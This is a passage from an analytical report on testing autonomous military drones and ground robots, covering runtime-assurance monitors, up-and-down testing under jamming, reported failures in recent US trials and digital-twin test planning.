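Once they have the log, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the same software on a bench. If the software repeats its mistake, they can change one input at a time until the mistake goes away. A replay can't prove that the repair works, because the repaired software may choose a different flight path from the one on which the camera recorded its images. Hobbs and colleagues therefore insist on closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes what the software senses next. Before their satellite flew its test, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with further flight hardware. The tests with the processor exposed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that the commands were coming too fast for the satellite to settle between them. Finding these problems on the ground cost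 far less than finding them in orbit would have, and a range team should likewise fly only for the failures that a bench can't produce.

After the repair, the testers repeat the trial that failed, along with some that the drone had passed, because a repair can break something else. Software can change quickly at this stage. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team that put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16, changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. At that pace, a failure rate calculated from all the flights together would not describe any single version of the software.

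### Bolder trials with runtime assurance

Testers who have only one prototype will be inclined to stop early. Runtime assurance lets them go further by using a simple, checked monitor that takes control from the autonomous software when the system is about to cross a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that the monitor's design doesn't depend on how the main controller works, which makes it useful for learned software that nobody can fully predict. The X-62A has such a monitor, which checks more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current.

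*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for drones on test ranges, known as TACE. A watchdog computer on board compares the drone's telemetry with limits the test director has set. If the drone breaks a limit, the watchdog takes over and commands the autopilot directly. The director can then resume the trial, repeat it with changes or go on to the next one while the drone is still in the air. A test unit at Edwards collected flight data on the system in February 2019 (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*).

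Newer systems intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, in the simplest form as

u = (1 − λ) u_desired + λ u_backup.

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1. The team flew the X-62A through fourteen scenarios in five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the system held every limit. Hobbs and colleagues think the main benefit for testing is that a guardrail that adjusts a command doesn't have to end the run, so testers get more data near the limits, where they consider it most valuable.

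The protection is weaker in some of the trials that need it most. The X-62A's guardrail relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and drilling a hole in a wing makes that model wrong. The missile device in the trial by Agte and colleagues works from satellite positions and is programmed to end the flight after a prolonged loss of the signal. In a jamming trial, the device might destroy the drone before the testers learn how the autonomy copes. Such a trial would need a safety system that gets the drone's position another way, for example from a radar on the ground.

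### When the guardrail hides the failure

A guardrail can also make the autonomy look better than it is. If a drone flies thirty trials without hitting the ground, the guardrail may have prevented the crashes. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports simulations of learned controllers with and without a guardrail. Without it, a measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled for a cart balancing a pole and tripled for a small quadrotor. The guardrail had both influenced the controllers' training and caught their errors, so the figures don't separate the two effects. This combination is a concern for testers because, as *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns, controllers trained with a guardrail always risk becoming dependent on it.

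A guardrail for the vehicle does not protect the mission either. A drone can stay within every limit on height and speed and still fly to the wrong village. In simulated driving, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that monitoring only the vehicle's safety did not keep the mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty.

The remedy is to record what the autonomy would have done. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a design in which the monitor receives the autonomy's intended command and calculates the closest safe command. Testers can log both throughout the trial. A growing gap between them shows that the autonomy is moving toward failure, even if the flight looks perfect from the ground.

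The log shows only what the autonomy was commanding when the monitor took over. The takeover changes the drone's path, so the autonomy's later commands respond to a different situation. To estimate what would have happened without the monitor, testers can load the drone's recorded state at the moment of takeover into a simulation and run the autonomy there with the monitor off. The simulation will have errors of its own, but it needs to be accurate for only a few seconds.

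Testers also have to decide how to count takeovers. Suppose that in 30 flights the drone succeeds 18 times and loses the truck 3 times, and the monitor takes over in the other 9. The failure rate is 10% if the testers count takeovers as passes and 40% if they count them as failures. Cautious monitors sometimes step in when the drone would have recovered, so the rate without the monitor is probably between the two. If a report gives only one figure, readers can't see how much it depends on the way takeovers were counted.

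### Up-and-down testing

Testers also have to choose how strong the stress should be in each trial. People who test explosives have faced this problem for decades. Each trial shows only whether a sample explodes, and they can't reuse one that has exploded. *Revisiting the Langlie procedure* (2024) describes this field, known as sensitivity testing, as measuring how readily a system breaks, fractures or explodes under various levels of stimulus, usually one trial at a time. The US military uses similar methods to estimate the probability that a projectile will go through armour, as Johnson, Freeman and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Comparison of Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques in the Department of Defense*.

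The best-known procedure is the up-and-down test. The testers raise the stress one step after the drone passes a trial and lower it one step after a failure. The stress levels soon cluster around the failure boundary, the level at which the drone fails half the time. The testers then fit a curve that gives the probability of failure at every level. NATO's standard for the friction sensitivity of explosives uses 30 trials of this kind.

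If testers lower the stress until the drone passes, say, six times in a row and call that level its limit, the result depends partly on the size of the steps between levels. The United Nations recommends a test like this for explosives, and Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, demonstrate the problem with the explosive PETN. They tested its sensitivity to friction, first with large steps between the loads and then with small ones. The large steps gave a limit of 80 newtons and the small steps 48. Because the official threshold is 80, the same material was classed as insensitive in the first test and sensitive in the second. The 50% level depends only on the material, so different procedures should converge on it.

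The method works for drones only if more stress always makes failure more likely. That is a reasonable assumption for a drone losing track of the truck under jamming, but not for one striking the wrong vehicle, if such strikes peak at moderate jamming.

### A worked example with jamming

Let x be the strength of the jamming at the drone's receiver relative to the signal, in decibels. Every 10 decibels multiply the jammer's relative power by ten, so at 30 decibels it is a thousand times as strong as the signal. Suppose that the probability of losing the truck follows the logistic curve

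P(fail) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/s)),

with m = 30 dB and s = 3 dB. The middle of the curve is m, and s sets how gradually it rises. At 27 dB the drone fails in 27% of trials, at 30 dB in half and at 33 dB in 73%.

An up-and-down test in steps of 3 dB might begin with a pass at 24 dB, a pass at 27, a failure at 30, a pass at 27 and another failure at 30. Once the test has settled, about 25 of every 30 trials will be at 27, 30 or 33 dB, and hardly any will be below 24. The testers learn a lot about the middle of the curve but very little about its lower tail, where an army would want to use the drone.

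They can still calculate the tail from the fitted curve, by solving the equation for x:

x = m + s ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 1%, this gives about 16.2 dB, and for p = 0.1%, about 9.3 dB. But the logistic curve was a choice. Engineers use the normal curve, the familiar bell curve added up from left to right, just as often. With the same mean and the same standard deviation (πs/√3, or about 5.4 dB), it gives different answers:

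| Share of trials that fail | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0 dB | 30.0 dB |
| 10% | 23.4 dB | 23.0 dB |
| 1% | 16.2 dB | 17.3 dB |
| 0.1% | 9.3 dB | 13.2 dB |

The curves nearly agree down to the 10% level, and 30 trials are too few to distinguish them, but at 0.1% they differ by almost 4 dB. In open air, where a jammer's power falls with the square of the distance, an army using the normal curve might let the drone come within 10 kilometres of a jammer, while one using the logistic curve would keep it about 16 kilometres away. At 10 kilometres, the failure rate under the logistic curve is nearly four times the rate under the normal curve. *Binary Outcome Models with Extreme Covariates* (2025) found the same kind of error in simulations, where models with too thin a tail underestimated the probability of extreme outcomes.

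Even if testers knew that the logistic curve was right, 30 up-and-down trials would not locate its 0.1% level precisely. By the usual large-sample approximation, the standard error is about 1.2 dB at the middle of the curve but about 9 dB at the 0.1% level, because any error in s is multiplied there by almost seven. More trials would reduce the standard error, but trials near the middle would still be of little help in choosing the right curve.

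Testers can use the biased coin design to find a jamming level at which fewer drones fail. They still reduce the jamming after every failure, but after a pass they raise it only some of the time and otherwise repeat the same level. To find the level at which 10% of drones fail, they raise the jamming after one pass in nine, chosen at random. At that level, the chance of a step down is 0.1 and the chance of a step up is 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1, so the trials settle there. In simulations by Christensen and Novik, this design located its target more accurately than the ordinary up-and-down test with a fitted curve, although they recommend around 100 trials for a reliable margin of error. For rarer failures, *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020) describes a method that moves the trials in stages toward levels where few drones fail, but it still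 has to assume a family of curves. A range with a few dozen drones can realistically aim to find the 10% level, but an estimate of the 0.1% level from the same data would depend mostly on the assumed curve.

### Worn parts and repeated faults

Fitting the curve also means assuming that the trials are independent and that the odds of failure depend only on the jamming. But parts wear with use, so a motor on its fortieth flight won't perform exactly as it did on its first. If testers always leave the strongest jamming until the afternoon, they may mistake the effect of a weakened battery for a jamming limit. They can vary the order of the trials, log the hours on each part and use several airframes, since no two are quite alike.

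Software doesn't wear out, and every drone carries an identical copy. A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so a fault in it recurs whenever its trigger does. Faults that depend on split-second timing are an exception and can seem random. If a failure recurs when the same software runs in a new airframe, replacing the motor won't fix it. Even thirty flights reveal nothing about the fault unless at least one includes the trigger, and one such flight may be enough.

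The difference also changes what a failure rate means. If worn motors cause a drone to fail in 1% of missions, an army that launches a hundred drones can expect to lose about one. If the 1% comes from low sun interfering with the camera at a certain angle, the army will lose none on most days, but it may lose nearly all of them if they fly when the sun is at that angle.

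## What have recent range trials of drones and ground robots found?

Real trials are seldom as orderly as the jamming example. Officials and journalists have described American trials from 2025 and 2026, but none of them reports that testers raised a single stress in steps until the machine failed. Testers jammed drones with whatever equipment they had, ran competitions, or showed commanders what a robot could do. Some of the failures were still instructive, but very few of the published results include the number of attempts.

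### The Artemis trial in Alaska

Over four days in late June 2025, two companies tried to fly attack drones into targets near Fairbanks, Alaska, while soldiers tried to jam them. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that tries out commercial technology for the armed forces, ran the trial as part of its Artemis project. Albon (2025) reports in *Jammed and confused* that DIU wanted to know whether the drones could find and track a target and hit it fairly accurately when jamming disrupted their navigation and radio links. AeroVironment brought the Red Dragon, which takes off from a rail and can navigate without satellites. Dragoon, an Arizona start-up, brought the Sender, which takes off vertically. Two Ukrainian companies also had Artemis contracts but were testing in Ukraine.

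AeroVironment did worse. Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that the company's drone at first failed to launch. On the second day, a Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Stockman evidently describes the same crash, and adds that the drone narrowly missed soldiers standing with their jamming equipment. Another of the company's drones flew a long way and hit a target using satellite navigation, but none hit anything once the jammers had blocked satellite navigation.

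That contrast is the most useful result of the trial, because one type of drone flew the same kind of mission with and without the stress. It suggests that the Red Dragon still depended on satellites more than its makers intended. It doesn't show that the rest of the system worked, since a drone with satellite navigation may be able to hit a parked vehicle by flying to known coordinates, even if its camera software recognises nothing.

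Dragoon's Sender drone had engine trouble and then navigation trouble. On the second day it flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. On the last day it recognised an M113, an armoured personnel carrier, and dived into it. Stockman reports that this counted as a success, although the M113 was not the intended target. Testers who score each function separately would record a pass for the strike and a failure for the choice of target. The failure matters more for a weapon that picks its own targets, because the same error could lead it to hit a civilian vehicle.

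Nobody had established the causes of the failures when the reporters left. Trent Emeneker, who managed the project for DIU, told Albon that jamming and software bugs interact and he couldn't explain the failures without analysing the data. He said the results were not what he had hoped for, and that both drones were getting closer to their targets by the end.

Even that improvement is hard to interpret, because the jamming was changing too. The soldiers set up six tall jammers on a mountaintop, some designed more than a decade earlier. At first the jammers had hardly any effect, but by the fourth day the soldiers had learned to use their equipment better, so the drones probably faced stronger jamming as their developers improved them. Neither report gives the strength of the jamming at the drone's receiver, so nobody can place the successes and failures on a curve like the one in the worked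 example. The trial showed that these prototypes could fail under jamming from a single platoon with partly outdated equipment, but not how much jamming they could withstand.

One drone at the event, a small quadcopter called the Archer made by the start-up Neros, did well. It hovered about 10 feet above the soldiers' heads while they tried to jam it, and its radio switched frequency each time. But the company's chief executive was flying it by hand, so the flight provided good evidence about the radio but none about whether a drone can navigate after losing its radio link.

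### Anduril's failures and the dispute over them

In November 2025 two news organisations reported failed tests at Anduril, which makes drones, drone boats and the software that coordinates them. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* draws on an Air Force test summary. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that month, one of the company's Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters also verified a video of a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025.

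The Wall Street Journal's main case, reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, dates from May 2025, when the US Navy tried to send out 30 drone boats. Boats did not accept the commands they received and went into idle by themselves. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises two more of the Journal's findings, both from August 2025. A mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before its first flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

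Anduril replied that it does "fail … a lot" and that this is how it makes progress. In the reply, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. It accused its critics of picking out a few anomalies. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established companies were trying to knock a newcomer down.

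The Eglin crashes are poor examples of deliberately testing a system to its limits, though the general principle is sound. A spokesperson told Reuters that Anduril pushes its systems to the limit and that failures are an intentional part of the process. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* also says that many of the failures happened under intentionally aggressive conditions. But Reuters reported that the first Eglin test was meant to see whether the drone could take flight and conduct surveillance after release, and an Air Force spokesperson called the event a demonstration. Neither description suggests that anyone was making conditions harder. A drone that crashes in such a test has failed at a basic function, under conditions well within any limits its makers would have promised.

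The Daily Wire also cites the Corona spy satellite programme, which failed 12 times before it returned usable film and later became a celebrated success. The example shows that a programme can recover from early failures, but not that early failures are a good sign, because writers who look for precedents remember the programmes that recovered and forget those that kept failing until they were cancelled.

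Reuters couldn't determine how many Altius flights had ended in failure, so its reporting doesn't establish a failure rate. Anduril gave it only loose totals of "hundreds of tests" and more than 2,000 hours of flight, which presumably include many tests nothing like a launch from an aircraft. If the two crashes occurred in 200 comparable flights, the failure rate is 1%, but if they occurred in a series of ten air launches, it is 20%. The number of drone boats is also uncertain. The Journal mentions 30 in the launch, The Daily Upside describes more than a dozen idling, and Chomsky's account of the company's reply mentions several under tow.

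Anduril reports that one Army brigade flew its Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties and performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. The sorties are good evidence that the aircraft can usually fly. The percentage means little without a definition of effectiveness, and the units may have differed in many ways besides their drones.

### Which failures taught something about autonomy

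Autonomous machines can fail for reasons unrelated to their autonomy. The jet's engine had sucked in a nail, which Anduril said came from a temporarily installed test instrument. That could have happened to a crewed aircraft, and the lesson is about looking after equipment on the ground. The company traced the Ghost X crash to a rotor, which is also a mechanical problem.

Engineers often program a machine to stop when it receives an order it can't accept, because stopping is usually safe. But a drone boat that stops among other vessels becomes an obstacle. Two months later, boats from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had a similar problem at another Navy event off California. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and while officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Testers of such boats should therefore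 make one stop on purpose to see whether the others avoid it.

Anduril's clearest lesson about autonomy came from the war in Ukraine, where soldiers found a weakness in its Ghost drones before range tests revealed it. The company sent about 40 early Ghosts there, and they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril says that it redesigned the aircraft after feedback from Ukrainian users and that the Ghost X then met new standards in the US government's electronic warfare tests.

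Testers learn most from a failure if they predict the result, record the trial adequately, find a cause specific enough to repair, and then repeat the trial under the same conditions (see the previous section).

The best public example is the crash of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics, a competitor of Anduril, is building for the US Air Force. It crashed shortly after take-off on April 6, 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the aircraft was a total loss but nobody was hurt. A review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the type was flying again by May 21. The reviewers presumably had good flight data, since an error like that would be hard to find from wreckage alone.

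David Alexander, the president of General Atomics, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the autopilot was new. The company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The new one, which has to handle sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, had flown about 43 times. The old software's long record did little to prevent a mistake in its replacement. Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force colonel, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the service's policy of taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations.

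The return to flight is weaker evidence of a successful repair than it may seem. Suppose the old fault brought down one flight in 43. Ten flights with the fault still in place would all go well with probability

(42/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Ten uneventful flights would therefore prove very little unless some were flown with the weight and balance that had led to the autopilot's error. General Atomics doesn't say whether its pilots and engineers recreated those conditions in the air, on a bench or in simulation.

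| Failure | Reported cause | Reported retest | Bears on autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Dragon hits a hill, June 2025 | Jammed navigation, with the software's part undiagnosed | No hit without satellite navigation by the end of the trial | Yes |
| Two Altius drones crash at Eglin, November 2025 | None | None | Unknown |
| Drone boats idle, May 2025 | Software fault | Anduril says testing resumed after a fix | Yes |
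| Ghost X spins and crashes, January 2025 | Rotor | Anduril says soldiers flew it again after a fix | No |
| Jet engine damaged, August 2025 | Nail from a test instrument | The jet first flew that October | No |
| YFQ-42A crashes, April 2026 | Autopilot error about weight and balance | Flying again by May 21 | Partly, since the fault lay in flight control and not in tactical decisions |

The accounts of these failures include no prediction of where or how the machine would fail. The closest thing to one is Emeneker's remark that the Alaska drones did worse than DIU expected. The developers may well have written down predictions and kept them private.

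### Demonstrations and tests

In a test, the system may do badly by criteria the organisers set beforehand, whereas in a demonstration the organisers expect success and arrange for an audience to see it. Both can involve live ammunition and difficult ground, and reporters tend to call either one a test. The headline *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) is typical, because the article describes a live-fire demonstration of coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles.

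Organisers who are 99% sure that an event will succeed learn very little from it on average. If it fails, however, they gain log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits of information, because they gave failure only a 1% chance. The collision off California was informative because it was unexpected. The Navy had designed the event to showcase its best drone boats, but learned that one stalled boat could lead to a crash.

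RACER, a DARPA programme to develop self-driving software for rough country, finished with a series of demonstrations and experiments. According to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), the software can drive any vehicle with suitable sensors, without satellite navigation or a mapped route. In October 2025, at Fort Hood in Texas, Army engineers used a multi-tonne RACER vehicle with a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket throws across a minefield to clear a path. Soldiers told Janes, a defence publisher, that they had been rehearsing since the start of the month. Rehearsal removes many of the surprises a test should contain, though it is sensible when working with that much explosive.

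A month later, RACER vehicles took part in an exercise that was closer to a test. At the Army's National Training Center in California, a cavalry regiment that plays the enemy sent smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance against troops who were free to react. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, said that robots could take over scouting trips of 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA quotes a sergeant who was pleased with the system, but doesn't report how many trips the vehicles made, how many they completed, or how often the opposing troops found them.

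The most obvious measure for such a programme is how far a vehicle drives before a person has to step in. In an earlier phase, according to Shephard's *DARPA RACER robotic vehicle programme approaches its second phase*, DARPA aimed for longer courses with fewer human interventions. In its closing announcement, DARPA says that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention but gives no distance. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the vehicles were reliable or lucky. DARPA also reports that developers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. That is useful to an army, but each retraining makes earlier trials a less reliable guide to how the vehicles will perform.

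DARPA ran another ground experiment in mid-October 2026 at Fort Knox in Kentucky. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four vehicles that searched rolling country as a team, then detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, also stress the vehicles' ability to hunt and coordinate attacks. A human operator had to approve every engagement, so the vehicles were not operating as autonomous weapon systems under the US definition.

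The approval step can hide the software's mistakes, as a runtime guardrail can. If the vehicles propose ten attacks and the operator refuses three because the targets are wrong, the exercise ends with seven correct engagements and no visible mistakes. To judge the software, testers have to log every proposal, including the refused ones, and what each target really was. They also need some targets that the vehicles should leave alone, because software that attacks everything it sees will get a perfect score on a range with only hostile targets.

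The Army's breaching trials at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, known as Sandhills 2.0, were more of a workshop. Breaching means opening a path through obstacles and minefields, usually under fire, and the Army would like machines to do as much of it as possible. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* reports on a day in August 2026 when soldiers and companies tried several devices on one range. A shotgun turret on a self-driving pickup truck destroyed two targets flying overhead. Small drones took off one after another from a container, a crew used software to look for mines in aerial photographs, and a second truck placed a line charge, which then detonated. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, adds that a person had to authorise the turret's fire and that soldiers and companies collected feedback for later designs.

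Trials with soldiers are a good way to find clumsy controls and unrealistic assumptions. They can't establish that the machines could breach a defended minefield, because a breach works only if every step does. If five independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Under fire the steps also stop being independent, since the smoke that hides one truck may blind the next. Axios doesn't report how many targets flew past the turret or how many charges the trucks tried to lay. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach while the enemy is watching and shooting, and it plans an assessment for early 2027 that may be more demanding.

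### The Pentagon's drone competitions

The largest recent trials are purchasing competitions. The Drone Dominance Program, which the Department of Defense launched in December 2025, invites companies to a series of contests called Gauntlets and orders more drones from those that score well. The contests do test the drones, and many companies lost, but they compare products on set missions and are not used to find where each one breaks.

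For the first Gauntlet, in February and March 2026, military operators flew one-way attack drones from 25 companies over about two weeks at Fort Benning in Georgia, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the operators had only a two-hour training session. Officials deliberately kept it short because they wanted drones that troops could learn quickly, which made the competition partly a form of validation. They warned that a capable drone might score badly if it was hard to fly.

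The scores can't be converted into probabilities, though. The winner, the British company Skycutter, received 99.3 points, about 12 more than Neros. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) explains that the assessment included the operators' opinions as well as the missions, and that Skycutter also ranked highly for its capacity to produce drones. For strikes with explosives, the published result was a list of companies that had shown "partial to full success". Officials called the ranking a snapshot, not a statement about the best drones in the industry. The winning model also received its orders through an optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't block, so its win is some evidence for the value of a cable but very little evidence about autonomy.

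The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, was bigger. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports 1,858 sorties by 23 models from 19 companies. Officials said all 11 models they evaluated at long distance "made it to 15 km", whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet.

The improvement may be real, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 24% is a share of drones. The later statement is about models, and a model may have "made it" on every flight or only once. Suppose nothing had improved and every flight still had a 24% chance of covering the distance. If each of the 11 models tried 20 times, the chance that all of them would succeed at least once is

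(1 − 0.76²⁰)¹¹ ≈ 0.96.

The models averaged about 81 sorties each across all missions, so 20 long flights per model is a plausible assumption. The entrants had also been through a qualifying event, to which each company brought 20 drones, according to the Department of Defense. Some of the progress may therefore come from eliminating weaker designs beforehand.

DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the second phase would add jamming of satellite navigation and communications. One winner, Perennial Autonomy, says that its drones proved reliable in "heavily contested conditions". The results Harper reports are not broken down by jamming and include neither the number of attempts for each kind of mission nor a hit rate. The Pentagon nevertheless used them to plan the purchase of about 60,000 drones. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reports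 that it ordered 14,000 of these from Neros, whose winning model can fly itself to a target an operator has selected. A buyer would most want to know how often the drone reaches the target after losing its link. The Pentagon may have that figure, and may have good reason to keep it from an enemy.

### Success rates without a number of attempts

| Trial | Published number of attempts | Published result |
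|---|---|---|
| Artemis, 2025 | None | One hit with satellite navigation, one on an unintended vehicle, several misses and crashes |
| Altius at Eglin, 2025 | None | Two crashes |
| RACER's final events, 2025 | None | Vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention |
| Sandhills 2.0, 2026 | None | Two flying targets destroyed, one line charge laid and detonated |
| Second Gauntlet, 2026 | 1,858 sorties, not divided by mission | Rankings, and 11 models that reached 15 km |

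None of these results gives a success rate for finding and hitting a target. Kohler (2026), in *Edwards launches “Game of Drones” to help deliver Drone Dominance*, describes a week of drone experiments with six industry partners in December 2025 but reports no results.

A perfect score is also hard to interpret without the number of launches. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Anduril's drones hit 100% of their targets at sea in Taiwan but doesn't give the number of launches. If there were two, a drone that normally hits only 22% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect score. With 60 launches, a drone would need to hit about 95% of the time to have the same chance.

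Anduril has published a proper count at least once. According to Defense Daily's *Anduril Touts Success Of New Loitering Munition In Live Tests*, the larger Altius-700M scored direct hits in all six missions of a trial in Utah in September 2023, three with inert warheads and three with live ones. By the same calculation, a weapon with a true hit rate of 61% would hit six out of six about one time in twenty. The result is encouraging but compatible with a rather mediocre weapon, and a company can also choose to announce only its successful trials.

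An outsider also cannot combine the six hits in Utah, the unknown number in Taiwan and the two crashes in Florida into one record for the Altius. The trials involved different versions and different tasks, and two of the three totals are missing. A short table with one line per launch would solve most of this. It would list the software version, the jamming at the receiver, the intended target and what the drone hit, and it would include launches the testers chose not to count. The table for four days in Alaska would probably fit on a page or two.

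## How does a digital twin choose which trials to run?

In the American trials of 2025 and 2026, the test conditions depended largely on which jammers the soldiers had or which missions a competition required. A team with a digital twin can simulate thousands of missions before the first flight, then use up its drones only on the few trials from which it is likely to learn the most.

### What a twin contains

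The attack drone's twin is built around the drone's actual decision software. The Department of Defense advises testers to run the exact software the real system uses whenever practical. An imitation could behave well in situations where the real code fails. Developers may not want to hand over their code, so the department suggests that contracts may have to secure access to it.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem for ships. Each developer supplies a compiled module, and the testers connect its inputs and outputs to the other modules without seeing its code.

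Engineers build models of the drone's body and sensors around the software, to simulate effects such as how the airframe responds to a gust and how low sun washes out the camera image. The twin also includes a copy of the range, with its terrain, its roads and the position and power of each jammer. It needs models of other actors too, including truck drivers, farmers on tractors and the soldiers who operate the jammers. These models are probably the weakest part of the twin, since people are harder to model than airframes.

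An ordinary simulation can contain the same parts, but engineers keep a twin matched to one machine. If the log of drone 17 shows that its battery holds 8% less energy than a new one, they enter that value in its twin and leave drone 18's twin unchanged. Near the failure boundary, a difference of 8% may decide whether the drone reaches the truck. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former Pentagon directors of operational testing, warn in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that a twin's value depends entirely on how accurately it represents reality, and that a poor one can mislead commanders with overly optimistic results.

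If drone 17 crashes, its twin becomes a record of that drone up to its last transmission. Engineers can still use the twin to reconstruct the crash, but it no longer represents a drone that the army can fly. To plan the next trial, they keep the parts of the model that all the drones share, such as the software and the shape of the airframe, and replace the battery and motor values with those of drone 18. After a series of destructive tests, they may therefore have a good model of the type but know each new drone only from its few flights.

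### The search, step by step

With two stresses, testers could simply simulate every combination on a fine grid, but thirteen stresses at five levels each make more than 1.2 billion. Search tools therefore use the early results to decide what to simulate next:

1. Choose the conditions to vary, set a range for each, and spread a first batch of simulated missions widely across them.
2. Fit a cheap approximate model to the results, so that a computer can estimate the outcome of a new mission almost instantly, without simulating it.
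3. Simulate another batch where the approximate model leaves the most doubt about whether the drone fails, along with some missions far from any earlier one.
4. Refit the model and repeat step 3 until the estimated boundary stops moving or the computing budget runs out.
5. Group the failures by cause.
6. Pick live trials from the different groups and from regions without failures, fly them, and correct the twin where it was wrong.

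Engineers call the model that takes little compute a surrogate model. The term is unrelated to surrogate aircraft, which carry a drone's software in early flights.

The doubt in step 3 can have two sources. If 50 out of 100 simulated drones fail at one setting, nobody can predict the next run, but the testers know that the failure rate is about 50%. At a setting far from any earlier run, they don't know the failure rate at all. More simulation can reduce only the second kind of doubt, so a search that keeps returning to settings with unpredictable outcomes wastes many of its runs. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off...*, a 2025 paper on surrogate model-based reliability analysis, describes a choice between exploring where the model is generally uncertain and refining the boundary it has already estimated. The search includes the missions far from earlier runs to find isolated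 pockets of failure that the first batch missed.

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) used a small neural network to choose which tests to run in a detailed simulator. They were testing drone software that has to avoid obstacles, and described each test by ten numbers giving the size and position of two boxes. After simulating 2,716 random layouts, they trained the network to predict how close the drone would come to a box. They then used it to screen large batches of new layouts, and simulated only the most promising. On average, 42% of these brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, compared with about 10% of random layouts.

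The network was trained on a single straight flight path, and its predictions worked less well on missions with other kinds of path. A drone that has just come out of a turn may react differently to the same two boxes. The 42% figure for near misses also comes from tests that the network selected for their danger, so it doesn't estimate how often the drone would get that close in normal use.

Step 5 matters because a search can find the same fault thousands of times. If the testers picked twelve failures at random, all twelve might come from one faulty line of code. Software can easily group failures by symptom, such as separating drones that never reached the road from those that dived at a tractor, but an engineer usually has to examine the internal logs to find the cause.

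### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built an early search tool of this kind, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), for naval test ranges. It searches for pairs of nearly identical missions with very different outcomes. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example in which a small shift of one obstacle determines whether an underwater vehicle hits it, or avoids it and then abandons its waypoint. Such pairs make diagnosis easier because few differences between the missions could explain the different outcomes.

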